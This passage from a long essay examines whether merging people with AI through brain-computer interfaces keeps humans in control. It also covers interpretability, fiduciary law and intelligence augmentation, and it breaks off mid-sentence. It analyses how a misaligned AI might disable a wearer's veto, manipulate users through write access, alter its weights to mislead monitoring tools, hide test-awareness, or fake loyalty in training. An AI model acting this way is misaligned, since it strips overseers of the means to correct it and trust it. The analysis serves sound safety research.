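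Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distorted beliefs in only 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual distorted actions in 0.018 percent, though they think the true rates are higher because many users never return to describe what happened. A Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

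Relying on an AI doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still go where they want. Dependence becomes dangerous when people lose a skill they need to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, suggests that trust matters here. Workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show which caused which.

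Sharma and colleagues connect these personal habits to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but the people in them mostly pass on the AI's judgments, economic and cultural life could move away from what people value even though every team still has a human member.

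### Could an AI be part of someone's mind?

*The Extended Mind* (1998), a philosophy paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, supports the idea that a device can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto hears about it, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then so did Otto before he looked it up, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

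Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person consults as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he nearly always has it and uses it, can easily find what he needs in it, and automatically trusts what it contains. He also wrote down each piece of information because he had consciously accepted it, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

An AI available through a phone or an implant could easily meet the conditions of constant use and easy access. The condition that the person accepted the information in the past would be harder to meet. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, while an AI produces answers that its user has never considered, and its maker can replace the model overnight. Clark and Chalmers consider dropping this condition, which would make it easier for the AI to qualify as part of the person's mind. But qualifying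 would then no longer imply that the person had ever agreed with what the AI contained.

Automatic trust is even more awkward for advocates of merging. The more readily people accept an AI's answers, the stronger the case for counting it as part of their minds, but the less likely they are to catch its mistakes. By this standard, Claude was closer to being part of the mind of someone who sent its messages word for word than of someone who questioned and rewrote them, even though the person who rewrote them had more control.

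The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the main objection to the extended mind. They argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a process with being part of it. The heart pumps blood through the kidneys, for example, but only the kidneys filter it. In the same way, a notebook may affect Otto's thinking although all the thinking happens in his head. Defenders reply that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of how it guides his behavior, not just because he is connected to it. The two sides disagree about whether storing information that someone will use is enough to count as mental activity, or whether mental activity requires the kinds of processes that brains carry out.

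Deciding whether an AI is part of a person's mind would not establish who controls the AI. "The Extended Mind" describes Otto, a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook for addresses. If somebody secretly changed an address in it, he would go to the wrong street whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. The paper's argument may still matter morally, because it would make tampering with the notebook more like tampering with his memory.

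### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person who merged completely with an AI would still exist. In *Artificial You* (2019), she says that advocates of merging often think of a person as a pattern, meaning the way someone's memories, thoughts and other mental features are organized. This makes it seem possible to survive a move from brain tissue to computer chips, as long as the pattern continues. But an upgrade that made someone vastly more intelligent would greatly change the pattern. Advocates need to say how much change a person can survive, and Schneider thinks they lack a good answer.

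If a person is only a pattern, a computer could run two copies of that pattern at once, and both would have an equal claim to be the original. The copies would then live separate lives, so they could not both be the same individual. If a person is instead a particular living brain, replacing that brain with chips ends the person. Nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness, and if they cannot, the result might behave like the person but experience nothing.

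One could reply that people already survive large changes. A seventy-year-old has little in common with the four-year-old she was, but most people would say she is the same person. This reply works fairly well for small improvements, such as a better memory, which Schneider need not reject, but it is less reassuring about McConaghy's plan, in which silicon eventually replaces the whole biological brain. A child also grows up largely by extending what was already there, whereas someone who merged with an AI might get most of their abilities from a system trained on other people's writing.

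Schneider's doubt affects the question of control because people want to merge partly to keep their place in the world. If the merged being is someone else, they have handed their place to a successor, even if that successor has complete control over its AI. But someone who uses an AI through a read-only headset keeps their whole brain, so Schneider's argument gives them little reason to worry about survival.

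### From "the AI is part of me" to "I control it"

Even if an AI became part of a person and the person survived, the person might not control the AI, because people do not control every part of themselves. In alien hand syndrome, which can follow brain damage, one hand may grab objects or undo buttons that the other has just fastened. The hand is part of the person, but sometimes the person can stop it only by holding it down.

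A person's own motives can also conflict. A man addicted to gambling may sincerely want to stop and still place another bet. Certain drugs for Parkinson's disease cause compulsive gambling in a minority of patients, some of whom experience the urge as their own until a doctor lowers the dose. These patients feel that they are choosing to gamble, though the drug has given them a motive they might reject on reflection. By Chin and colleagues' definition, someone can therefore lose control to a compulsion even when no outside agent takes over.

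People can also control things that are not part of them. A driving instructor's brake works even if it doesn't feel like an extension of her body. She needs a clear view of the road, enough time to react, and a pedal that the learner cannot disable. An AI could give its user similar protection while remaining an obviously separate machine.

An attached AI would probably be harder to control than a comparison with ordinary parts of the body suggests. The parts of a healthy person cooperate most of the time, which could be used as an argument for merging. But those parts developed together and share one body, so harming the whole benefits few of them. An attached AI would have a different history and might continue to run after its partner died. Unlike a craving, it could also plan, so it might deliberately manipulate its partner.

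The ways people restrain their own impulses may be a more useful model. A gambler can ask casinos to refuse him entry, and a drinker can give her car keys to a friend before a party. These arrangements work because they don't depend on how the person feels when tempted. Someone with an attached AI might want a switch that the AI could not operate, and a trusted person who could use it if the AI had affected the wearer's judgment. But the trusted person would then have power over the wearer, much as others had power over the woman with epilepsy when they decided whether she could keep her implant.

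### Two proposals for keeping the human in charge

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that AI is becoming part of how people think and try to make this safe. They argue that developers cannot achieve alignment just by restricting the AI from outside, because it already affects what users notice and which choices they consider. Developers should instead treat the person and the AI as a single system, designed so that each limits the other. They call this cognitive co-regulation. People would set goals, interpret situations and make value judgments, while the AI searched for patterns and explored alternatives.

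Gutoreva and colleagues see the danger in delegation without structure. They worry that generative AI takes over weighing evidence and deciding what to believe, and that independent judgment could eventually become too hard to regain. They do not object to people losing old skills, which also happened with writing and calculators. They suggest requiring an AI to justify its claims, indicate its uncertainty and draw on varied sources. A user who saw three conflicting sources instead of one confident answer would at least have to choose between them.

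These rules are sensible for a chatbot, but the paper states a position and does not test them. Its suggested measures of success also need work. One is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. This measure is symmetrical, so it can show how closely the two are linked but not whether the AI is following the person or the person is copying the AI.

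Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions, which comes closer to measuring independence. But a person could score well by rejecting good advice, as people did when they overruled an AI that was more accurate than they were at spotting fake hotel reviews. Planting errors in the AI's advice, as inspectors might do with human reviewers, would be a better test. Co-regulation also runs into the off-switch problem, because if an AI had a reason to resist its partner's limits, someone would still have to restrict it from outside.

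*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* considers which kind of hardware would let people make decisions that were truly their own. It assumes that consent is genuine only if the person's own brain does the thinking behind it. For example, if an attached computer drafted a thousand contracts an hour, the person could sign them all but could consent only to those they had understood.

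The model expresses this as a limit. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity, and let *g* be the amount of thinking about consent that a person can do. This amount rises with the brain's capacity and with the flow of information between brain and machine. But the brain has to process that flow, so the flow cannot exceed Φ either. The most that a person with an implant can manage is therefore

*g*(Φ, Φ),

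however powerful the attached computer becomes.

A brain organoid would avoid this limit because its living tissue counts as part of the person's brain in the model. If the organoid adds a capacity of *s*, the limit rises to *g*(Φ + *s*, Φ + *s*). But the model assumes that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the person's identity. The recommended compromise is a hybrid of implant and organoid, which needs a smaller organoid for the same total capacity and so poses less risk to identity.

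The argument about implants usefully explains why a faster computer cannot by itself give someone more authority over what the computer does. The case for the hybrid is weaker. In the model, a hybrid has a controlled identity risk and an unlimited capacity for consent, but both depend on *s*. Keeping the organoid small limits the capacity for consent, and enlarging it raises both that capacity and the risk to identity.

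The model also gives implants an identity risk of zero, because it measures that risk by the size of the organoid. Gilbert and colleagues' interviews suggest this is wrong, since a purely electronic device left some people feeling estranged from themselves. If a large organoid could turn someone into a different person, it is also unclear why its thinking should count as the original person's consent.

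## What happens if the attached AI has goals of its own?

When an attached AI pursues something the person would reject, the person most needs a way to stop it, and the AI has the most reason to interfere with that. Critics of merging therefore argue that a link to an AI is safe only if somebody has already solved the problem it was meant to solve, which is keeping AI from acting against people's wishes.

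### The alignment dilemma

In a comment that a reader quotes under niplav's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman calls the idea of creating an aligned AGI through a BCI "quite dubious," because people would first need an aligned AGI to connect to, which makes the link superfluous. He adds that the aligned AGI could provide a link later if people still wanted one for other reasons. niplav argues that a misaligned AI connected to someone's brain might take control of that person, or would at least have a reason to get rid of them.

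The full argument has five premises, and people can dispute all of them.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The AI has goals, and they are either right or wrong | Its goals might be mostly right, or it might have none |
| If its goals are right, the link adds little safety | It might still misunderstand what people want, and a link might help them correct it |
| If its goals are wrong, it has a reason to get around the person | Its goals might be modest, or it might also value accepting correction |
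| The link makes this easier | A link that only reads the brain might add little to what the AI could do through a screen |
| The person could not notice or prevent it | The AI might be too weak to succeed, or other people might stop it |

The division into right and wrong goals is the easiest premise to attack. niplav assumes that AI systems are maximizers, which pursue a goal as far as they can. One reason for this assumption is that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of a less single-minded system. niplav therefore concludes that merging could help only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximizer. Many systems may not be maximizers, just as Thorstad wants money but will not rob a bank. But developers cannot yet assume that their systems are aligned. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI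 Security Institute, examined a model that had targeted real people during a test. It found that in simulated reruns the model often attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

Shulman's half of the argument is harder to dispute. If an AI already does what people want and accepts correction, they can direct it from a keyboard. Musk wanted the interface ready before superintelligence arrived, but Shulman's comment suggests that people lose little by aligning the AI first and connecting to it afterward. That order works only if they have time to solve alignment.

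### Write access and read access

An AI on an ordinary computer can influence people only through what they see and hear. People have long practice in resisting it, because they live among others who flatter, bargain and lie. niplav argues that the brain has no comparable defense against an opponent that can send signals straight to its neurons. Restricting a device to a few regions and a few bits would make the link less useful and might not contain the AI's influence, because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments.

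Today's stimulators are much too crude to put a plan into someone's head, but manipulation may need less precision than teaching does. A device could weaken a person's veto by leaving them calmer or less attentive when a decision came up, without making them believe anything in particular. niplav makes a theoretical argument and cites no case in which an AI has done this.

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe a slower danger. Brains change with use, so a device that both reads and influences brain activity could gradually make its wearer more dependent on it or more open to its influence. Even without a hostile plan, an AI trained to increase speed or engagement might learn to nudge the wearer's mood because doing so raised its score.

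Read access is less dangerous because the AI cannot change brain activity through the device. niplav does not consider direct takeover of the brain a concern in this case, and mentions only that the AI would learn about human psychology faster. This learning matters more if the AI also talks to the wearer. With a good enough reading of the brain, the AI could find out whether an argument is working, rather than guess from the wearer's face as a salesman would, and adjust its next sentence.

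A device also doesn't need to send current into the brain to influence it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two consumer headbands, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor brain waves during sleep and respond with sound meant to alter them. Such a product reads the brain, acts on it and reads the result, even though its sensor might be described as read-only. A risk assessment should therefore cover what the AI can show or play to the wearer as well as what the electrodes can do.

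For now, weak decoders limit the danger from an AI reading brain signals. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, existing systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts or decode deep mental states without extensive cooperation and training. One decoder trained on hours of a person's brain scans could only paraphrase the words they had in mind. Designers could also limit what reaches the AI. If separate software turned brain signals into commands such as "cursor left," the AI would receive only those commands and nothing about the wearer's mood.

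### Why a misaligned AI would want the veto gone

Giving a person a veto over the AI recreates the off-switch problem, except that the switch is now a brain the AI is directly connected to. niplav concludes that removing the human would help the AI achieve almost any goal the human does not share.

The AI could remove the person's veto while keeping the person attached. People have legal identities, bank accounts, bodies and friends who trust them, all of which an AI might find useful, so it might benefit most from a partner who stayed attached and kept agreeing. Outsiders would probably find this harder to recognize than a machine that had openly cut off its human, because the person would seem content with every decision.

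A BCI also creates a weakness that a keyboard doesn't have. Someone who types "no" can see the word on the screen, but someone whose brain signals mean "no" has to rely on software to interpret them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that wearers cannot easily check the interpretation, and that the system may act on it within milliseconds, before they can take it back. As sensors wear out, the software may also start to fill in missing signals. They warn that this could go from helpful repair to inventing intentions the person never had.

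An ordinary fault could therefore turn an objection into approval, and a misaligned AI that controlled the decoder would have a reason to do so deliberately. A physical stop button with its own simple circuit would avoid this problem. Designers could also make the AI wait for confirmation before any action that is hard to undo, but competitors would be tempted to skip the wait regardless of their own AI's goals.

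A simple model shows when safeguards might deter a misaligned AI. Suppose the AI could achieve all its goals if nobody interfered, and the person's vetoes prevent it from achieving a share *v* of them. If it tolerates the vetoes, it achieves 1 − *v*. If it tries to get around them, people catch it and shut it down with probability *c*, so it achieves 1 − *c* on average. It does better by tolerating the vetoes whenever *c* is greater than *v*.

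If vetoes reduce what the AI can achieve by only 5 percent (*v* = 0.05), a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But if the person would veto its main aim, *v* is close to 1 and only near-certain detection would deter it. Close supervision therefore works best on an AI whose goals are only slightly wrong. This result also depends on the AI calculating its chances correctly. An overconfident system might try anyway, though a failed attempt would at least give people a warning.

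### A close check on a partly aligned AI

Supporters of coupling can reply that most AI systems will be neither perfectly aligned nor determined to resist. An AI might share most of its partner's aims, misjudge some situations and accept correction when it does. A person who noticed its mistakes early could make it safer. niplav leaves room for this, but wants supervision in addition to alignment. Ideally, an AI's good intentions would be the first line of defense, and it would tolerate the other safety measures. niplav complains that most arguments for BCIs start with an unaligned AI.

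Whether a close link helps overall depends on how many AIs cooperate, make mistakes or resist. Suppose 100 people each attach an AI. Sixty of the AIs already do what their partners want, 30 make serious mistakes but accept correction, and 10 have their own goals and resist. Suppose also that the link lets people catch half of the mistakes, preventing 15, but doubles the number of resisting AIs that escape control, from four to eight. The link is then worthwhile only if losing control of an AI is less than 3.75 times as bad as one of those mistakes. A loss of control that was permanent, or that affected people other than the AI's partner, would probably be much worse than that.

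These numbers are invented, but they show what a designer should try to change. A person can catch the AI's mistakes through a screen or a read-only device, while write access to the brain mostly helps the AIs that resist. Partial alignment is therefore a good reason to supervise an AI closely, but doesn't do much to justify letting it change its supervisor's brain.

### Attaching something that has no goals

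Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal, tries to avoid the dilemma by giving people an AI with no goals. Its supporters wanted to speed up alignment research without handing the work to autonomous agents. They preferred base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not further trained to act as assistants. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and it easily drifts off the subject because its training does not reward it for steering toward a particular result. The person does all the steering and keeps the long-term plan.

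The main example of a cyborgist tool is Loom, which displays a model's writing as a branching tree. The model produces several continuations of a passage, the person chooses one, and the model continues from there. The person can also cut off a branch or return to an earlier one. With eight continuations at each step, 50 choices convey 150 bits of information. One early user reported that they could steer a text in any direction without writing a word.

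If the model really has no goals, it has no reason to try to remove the person's veto. But the person can choose only from what the model generates. If every continuation of an argument contains the same error, choosing among them will not remove it. A base model has also learned from stories and letters by people who scheme, so it can produce characters who pursue goals even if the model itself does not. One commenter on the proposal thinks that if a cyborg went wrong, its goals would probably emerge from the combination and be ones that neither the person nor the model started with, but still expects cyborgs to be, in many ways, much easier to align than AI.

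Cyborgism's supporters themselves identify the more practical problem that usefulness and agency tend to go together. They compare this to missile design, where engineers can improve the shape and aim but cannot predict every gust of wind, so at some point the best way to improve accuracy is to let the missile correct its own course. Research tools may likewise be given more agency to make them more useful, especially since a record of the person's choices could be used to train an AI to make those choices itself. Supporters also worry that other researchers would use the tools to make AI more capable.

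The evidence that cyborgism works is mostly anecdotal. The early user who steered texts with Loom said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had not directly helped much with alignment research, though using it had taught them a lot about how such models behave. Since then, AI companies have put much of their effort into agents, such as the Google system that worked by itself for 11 hours to speed up software. Cyborgism could still suit researchers who are willing to work more slowly to have more control.

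An artificial extension of the brain might also avoid having separate goals if it were built like the brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it is possible in principle to build a prosthesis with the brain's own basic architecture and integrate it gradually. Someone who expanded their intelligence this way might stay roughly human and keep their original values, whereas adding a program very unlike a brain could change how the original brain worked. niplav mentions a version that would add simulated cortical columns, which are small repeating units of the cortex.

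An extension of this kind would have no goals from earlier training. It would have to learn from the brain it joined, and a similar architecture would not determine what it learned. Two people with the same kind of brain can still want opposite things. The idea shows that an attached part need not be a separate agent, but nobody has built such an extension, and the idea gives no reason to expect one before powerful AI.

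Another reader of niplav's essay proposes connecting human brains to one another instead of to a general-purpose AI. Narrow AI would be used only to translate between them, since no two brains are organized in exactly the same way. The reader sees no danger in this because humans are presumably aligned with human values on average. That assumption is doubtful for any particular group, and whoever controlled the translation could alter what the members believed they were telling one another.

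### Learning human values from brain data

A BCI might also help people align an AI before anyone attaches it to a brain. An AI that learns values from human feedback usually has only ratings or written comments to learn from. Brain recordings could add information about how people react to an outcome, including doubts they did not mention. niplav, who discusses this only briefly, also thinks that understanding the brain better might help researchers interpret artificial neural networks.

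Researchers have begun to build models that could process such data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe "brain foundation models," which learn general patterns from large collections of recordings. The models are trained to predict hidden parts of a recording, much as a language model predicts words. One such model, BrainLM, learned from 6,700 hours of brain scans, and another, BrainWave, from more than 40,000 hours of electrical recordings. They were built for tasks such as diagnosing disease, and they provide no evidence yet on whether brain data contains human values in a form that an AI could use.

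More data would not remove the need for judgment. A flash of disgust might reflect a moral objection, a prejudice or an upset stomach, and people often decide on reflection that their first reaction was wrong. An AI trained to produce favorable brain activity might also learn to produce it without the outcome people wanted. Claude users gave a thumbs-up to some conversations that could have harmed them, and brain signals could be just as misleading.

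One clear advantage of this use of BCIs over merging is that no AI would need a live connection to anybody's brain. Volunteers could provide the recordings in a laboratory, and developers could train the AI on them later. A failure would waste the data without giving a misaligned system access to a person. The recordings would still need protection, because a company could also use them to make an AI more persuasive.

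### Following the AI's reasoning

niplav's idea of following an AI's reasoning through a BCI would be easiest to apply to an approval-directed AI, which chooses the actions it expects its overseer to approve. The person could watch for attempts to hide information inside innocent-looking thoughts, and object to a bad plan before the AI carried it out.

This kind of supervision works only if the AI's reasoning is visible, and that reasoning is becoming harder to see. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A faster link might help a person read the written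 steps, but it would not reveal reasoning that the model never writes down.

Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates these numbers into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to preserve useful information.

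While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not mention this in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the finding with other methods. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

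Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its working systems now use tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's team had also shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could produce results sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

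A person with a BCI would depend on the same tools to translate the model's raw numbers into something a brain can make sense of. A faster link would deliver the translation sooner but wouldn't make it more accurate. The person could also check only a little of it, because people take in information slowly. niplav adds that an AI that understood the tools and human psychology well enough might change its own weights, the numerical settings it acquired in training, so that the tools displayed something designed to manipulate the person inspecting it. A read-only BCI would not prevent this, because the influence would come through what the person saw. Automatic monitors and outside reviewers could help somewhat, since the AI would have to mislead them as well.

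### A legal duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to impose fiduciary duties on providers of AI that interprets brain signals. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests first. The law imposes this duty because a client cannot easily check how a lawyer uses the power the client has given them. BCI wearers are in an even weaker position, since they cannot observe how the software interprets their brain signals.

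The proposal includes three duties. The duty of loyalty would forbid a company from putting its profits or a third party's interests ahead of the wearer's interests. The duty of care would require it to test and monitor the system and to support the wearer's ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality would let it share brain data only for the wearer's benefit and with their explicit consent.

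Developers would also build these duties into the software. One model would interpret brain signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian model" would block any action or data transfer that broke the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine someone with paralysis using a robotic arm that detects the brain preparing to reach before the person is aware of intending to. The guardian would let the system use this signal to get ready, but not to start moving the arm. The system would also regularly compare its predictions with what the person went on to do, and recalibrate if they diverged.

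Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that designing the guardian is itself an alignment problem, and that a model might learn to appear loyal during training and then pursue something else. The guardian's job is at least narrower than a general assistant's. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a system cannot export raw brain data, but they cannot prove that it serves the wearer's best interests, because nobody can define those interests precisely enough. An overly cautious guardian would cause a different problem by refusing the wearer's harmless requests.

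Bhattacharjee and colleagues draft an amendment for privacy statutes that would place duties on companies by making any business that handles brain data a "Fiduciary Data Controller." The business would have to test for manipulative AI, continuously monitor any AI agent that interpreted brain data, and make important decisions explainable to regulators, auditors or consumers. A court could then penalize a company that sold brain data to advertisers or adjusted a device to encourage spending. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that an independent trust could hold the data, so that a company short of money could not simply decide to exploit it.

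These rules would work well against a company that wanted to exploit its customers, which may be the more immediate danger. They would work less well against an AI with its own goals, since a lawsuit could cost its maker money but would affect the AI only if somebody shut it down. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm is done, and wearers may never complain about influence they did not notice. Regular audits would therefore matter more than complaints. Companies might also avoid the rules by moving to countries with weaker ones, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues call for international standards.

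The duty to explain decisions would run into the problem that Lindsey describes. A company cannot reliably explain why its AI acted if its tools for reading the AI are unreliable. Regulators could accept a plausible explanation, which would make the duty nearly worthless, or refuse to allow the device until the company had a better one. A legislature could require the stricter choice by banning AI systems from writing to the brain until they had passed independent tests for manipulation. The draft amendment requires companies to test their systems but does not make permission to sell a device depend on the results.

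## Would smarter people, with no AI attached, lower the risk?

Raising human intelligence without attaching an AI avoids the danger of connecting people to a system with its own goals. Supporters also expect less from it than Musk expects from merging. They accept that augmented people could not compete with a superintelligence, but hope these people could work out how to align one or would recognize that nobody should build one yet. The plan could fail if the extra intelligence sped up AI development more than safety research, or if AI arrived while the augmented people were still children. Timing is the more serious problem, and the plan's best-known supporters think it can work only if the world first stops developing AI.

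### How Yudkowsky came to favor augmentation

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered working on augmentation at the start of his career and chose AI instead. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that he did not expect anyone to make people smarter than today's geniuses soon enough to affect the development of AI. The brain did not evolve to be upgraded, and small changes in its chemistry can cause mental illness. Regulators might forbid experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their field. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would not help much, since many people already have an IQ of 140 and a safety project could hire them.

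He therefore refused to put off safety research in the hope that augmented people would do it better, because the wait could be fatal if AI proved easier than augmentation. But he said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented people arrived first, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a method easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

By 2025 Yudkowsky gave augmentation a much larger role. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers cannot tell when they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had found a way to turn lead into gold. In most sciences, people can try again after a failed experiment, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave no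 one alive to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who would notice when they were rationalizing and would expect an idea to work only when it did.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people would be unable to check its answer. They trust modestly augmented people more because they would still have ordinary human brains and emotions, though larger changes might cause their values to drift.

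Yudkowsky also changed his mind about stopping AI. In 2008 he wrote that halting a technology tends to require impossible unanimity. He and Soares now call for a halt before anything else, because they think even researchers well beyond Einstein's level would probably need years or decades to solve alignment. He seems to have lost hope that ordinary researchers will solve it, without becoming more optimistic about how quickly biological augmentation can work. In their online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments cannot monitor AI development forever and will need "some other off-ramp." They consider augmentation the most promising one but want people to explore others too.

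Yudkowsky and Soares assume that sufficiently intelligent people would also know the limits of their own ideas. Einstein is an awkward example, since he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. They could answer that this is why they want people beyond his level, but no such person is known. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one reader suggests a simpler remedy. If the main fault is overconfidence, an organization could routinely require near-certainty before it acts. Another reader thinks alignment is about as hard as other technical fields and mostly needs more time, money and researchers.

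### Four arguments that intelligence favors safety

The fullest case for augmentation as a defense against AI comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who writes as TsviBT and works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025), he argues that HIA would lower the risk of human extinction from AI. In the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects every reason he can find to think the opposite, including some he does not believe. He assumes that anyone can gain 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius.

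TsviBT begins with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect bias toward the status quo. If someone objects to raising a quantity, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be better. If lowering it would also be bad, the objector has to explain why the present level is best. TsviBT doubts that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and he finds it implausible that today's level is ideal. He infers that raising intelligence would probably help, but adds that this is not really a proof.

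His first answer is the weak point, because a less intelligent humanity might never build a superintelligence, so in this case lowering intelligence could well reduce the risk. The most dangerous level of intelligence may be one at which people can build such a machine but cannot align it, and humanity may be there now. If so, either raising or lowering intelligence could help, and the test would not show how large the change would have to be. TsviBT also gives a reason why the present level might be special. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change could weaken the institutions that restrain dangerous technology.

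TsviBT next argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, making an AI that causes havoc is easier than making one that helps. Developers of dangerous AI can also learn from each failure until they succeed, whereas people aligning a superintelligence may get only one attempt and so have to rely more on theory. Extra brainpower should therefore help most with alignment, the harder task.

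This shows that safety needs ideas, but not that augmented people would produce them faster than ideas for making AI more capable. In his second essay, TsviBT explains why they might not. Someone trying to make AI more capable can run an experiment, see whether it worked and combine the result with other people's methods. Alignment researchers, however, often make progress by discovering that a whole class of solutions fails. Newcomers have to understand those failures before they can contribute, so a thousand extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Alignment may also depend more on patience and humility, which an IQ test does not measure.

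He also expects abundance to weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases and inventing cheaper forms of energy, companies would find it harder to argue that the world needed to risk building AI for the same benefits. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI and on educating gifted children. TsviBT suspects that some of these children turn to AI after unhappy years at school, though he doesn't know whether this is true of 4 or 40 percent of researchers.

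History does not clearly support him. He points out that life has improved over several centuries as people grew richer, but the countries leading the development of AI are also among the richest in history, and wealth pays for data centers as well as regulators. Abundance would weaken the public case for AI more than it would weaken the private motives of companies and governments that want to build it before their rivals.

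Finally, TsviBT expects highly intelligent AI researchers to grasp the danger of their work and stop. They would see it as immediately as someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood sees the danger in a pandemic's first thousand cases, while others wait for the hospitals to fill. He accepts that clever people can fool themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. If most of the world's obviously smartest people also opposed building superintelligence, the remaining researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance.

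A reader of the second essay objects that if IQ scores follow the usual bell curve worldwide, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is a serious difficulty even under assumptions that reduce the number to about a million. Ten years ago, one could explain their inaction by saying they had never thought about AI, but that explanation is now much weaker. The reader concludes that strategic judgment may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. TsviBT replied that he was still thinking this through, but he guessed that augmentation would be very valuable anyway, and that people should also look for ways to influence other traits, for example through good parenting. He could also argue that people far above 145 would behave differently, but there are too few of them to check.

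### Would AI development speed up too?

Some of the extra geniuses would presumably join AI companies, because the work pays well, carries prestige and suits people who like difficult puzzles. TsviBT accepts this objection but replies that it describes a fault in society. He argues that if society sends so many of its cleverest people into dangerous work, somebody has to find out how to change that, and the problem looks hard enough to need more brainpower. He gives the same answer to people who say the world needs wisdom more than intelligence, since good judgment is also a difficult mental task.

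TsviBT's reply gives augmented people something useful to do, but it does not show that they would do it first. A person could agree that the incentives are bad and still want to fix them before adding more talent. TsviBT also questions the sincerity of critics who say intelligence makes things worse but do not spend time trying to find out why. Their argument could be correct even if he is right about them.

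In the second essay he divides AI research into two kinds. "Red" research scales up proven ideas with a lot of money and computing power. "Blue" research looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. He expects augmentation to speed up Blue research most directly, because it depends most on difficult ideas. Blue research is also the hardest to regulate. Red research would benefit less directly, but companies could use their money to recruit augmented people. Regulation would gain least, because passing a law depends on meetings, explanations and negotiations that a few geniuses could do little to shorten.

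A simple calculation shows what would have to happen for safety to win a race. Suppose that with today's researchers alignment would take 40 years and superintelligence 20. If augmentation doubled the speed of both, they would take 20 years and 10. Superintelligence would still come first, and governments would have ten fewer years to prepare. In general, if alignment would take *A* years and superintelligence *C* years, and augmentation makes them *a* and *c* times faster, alignment comes first only when

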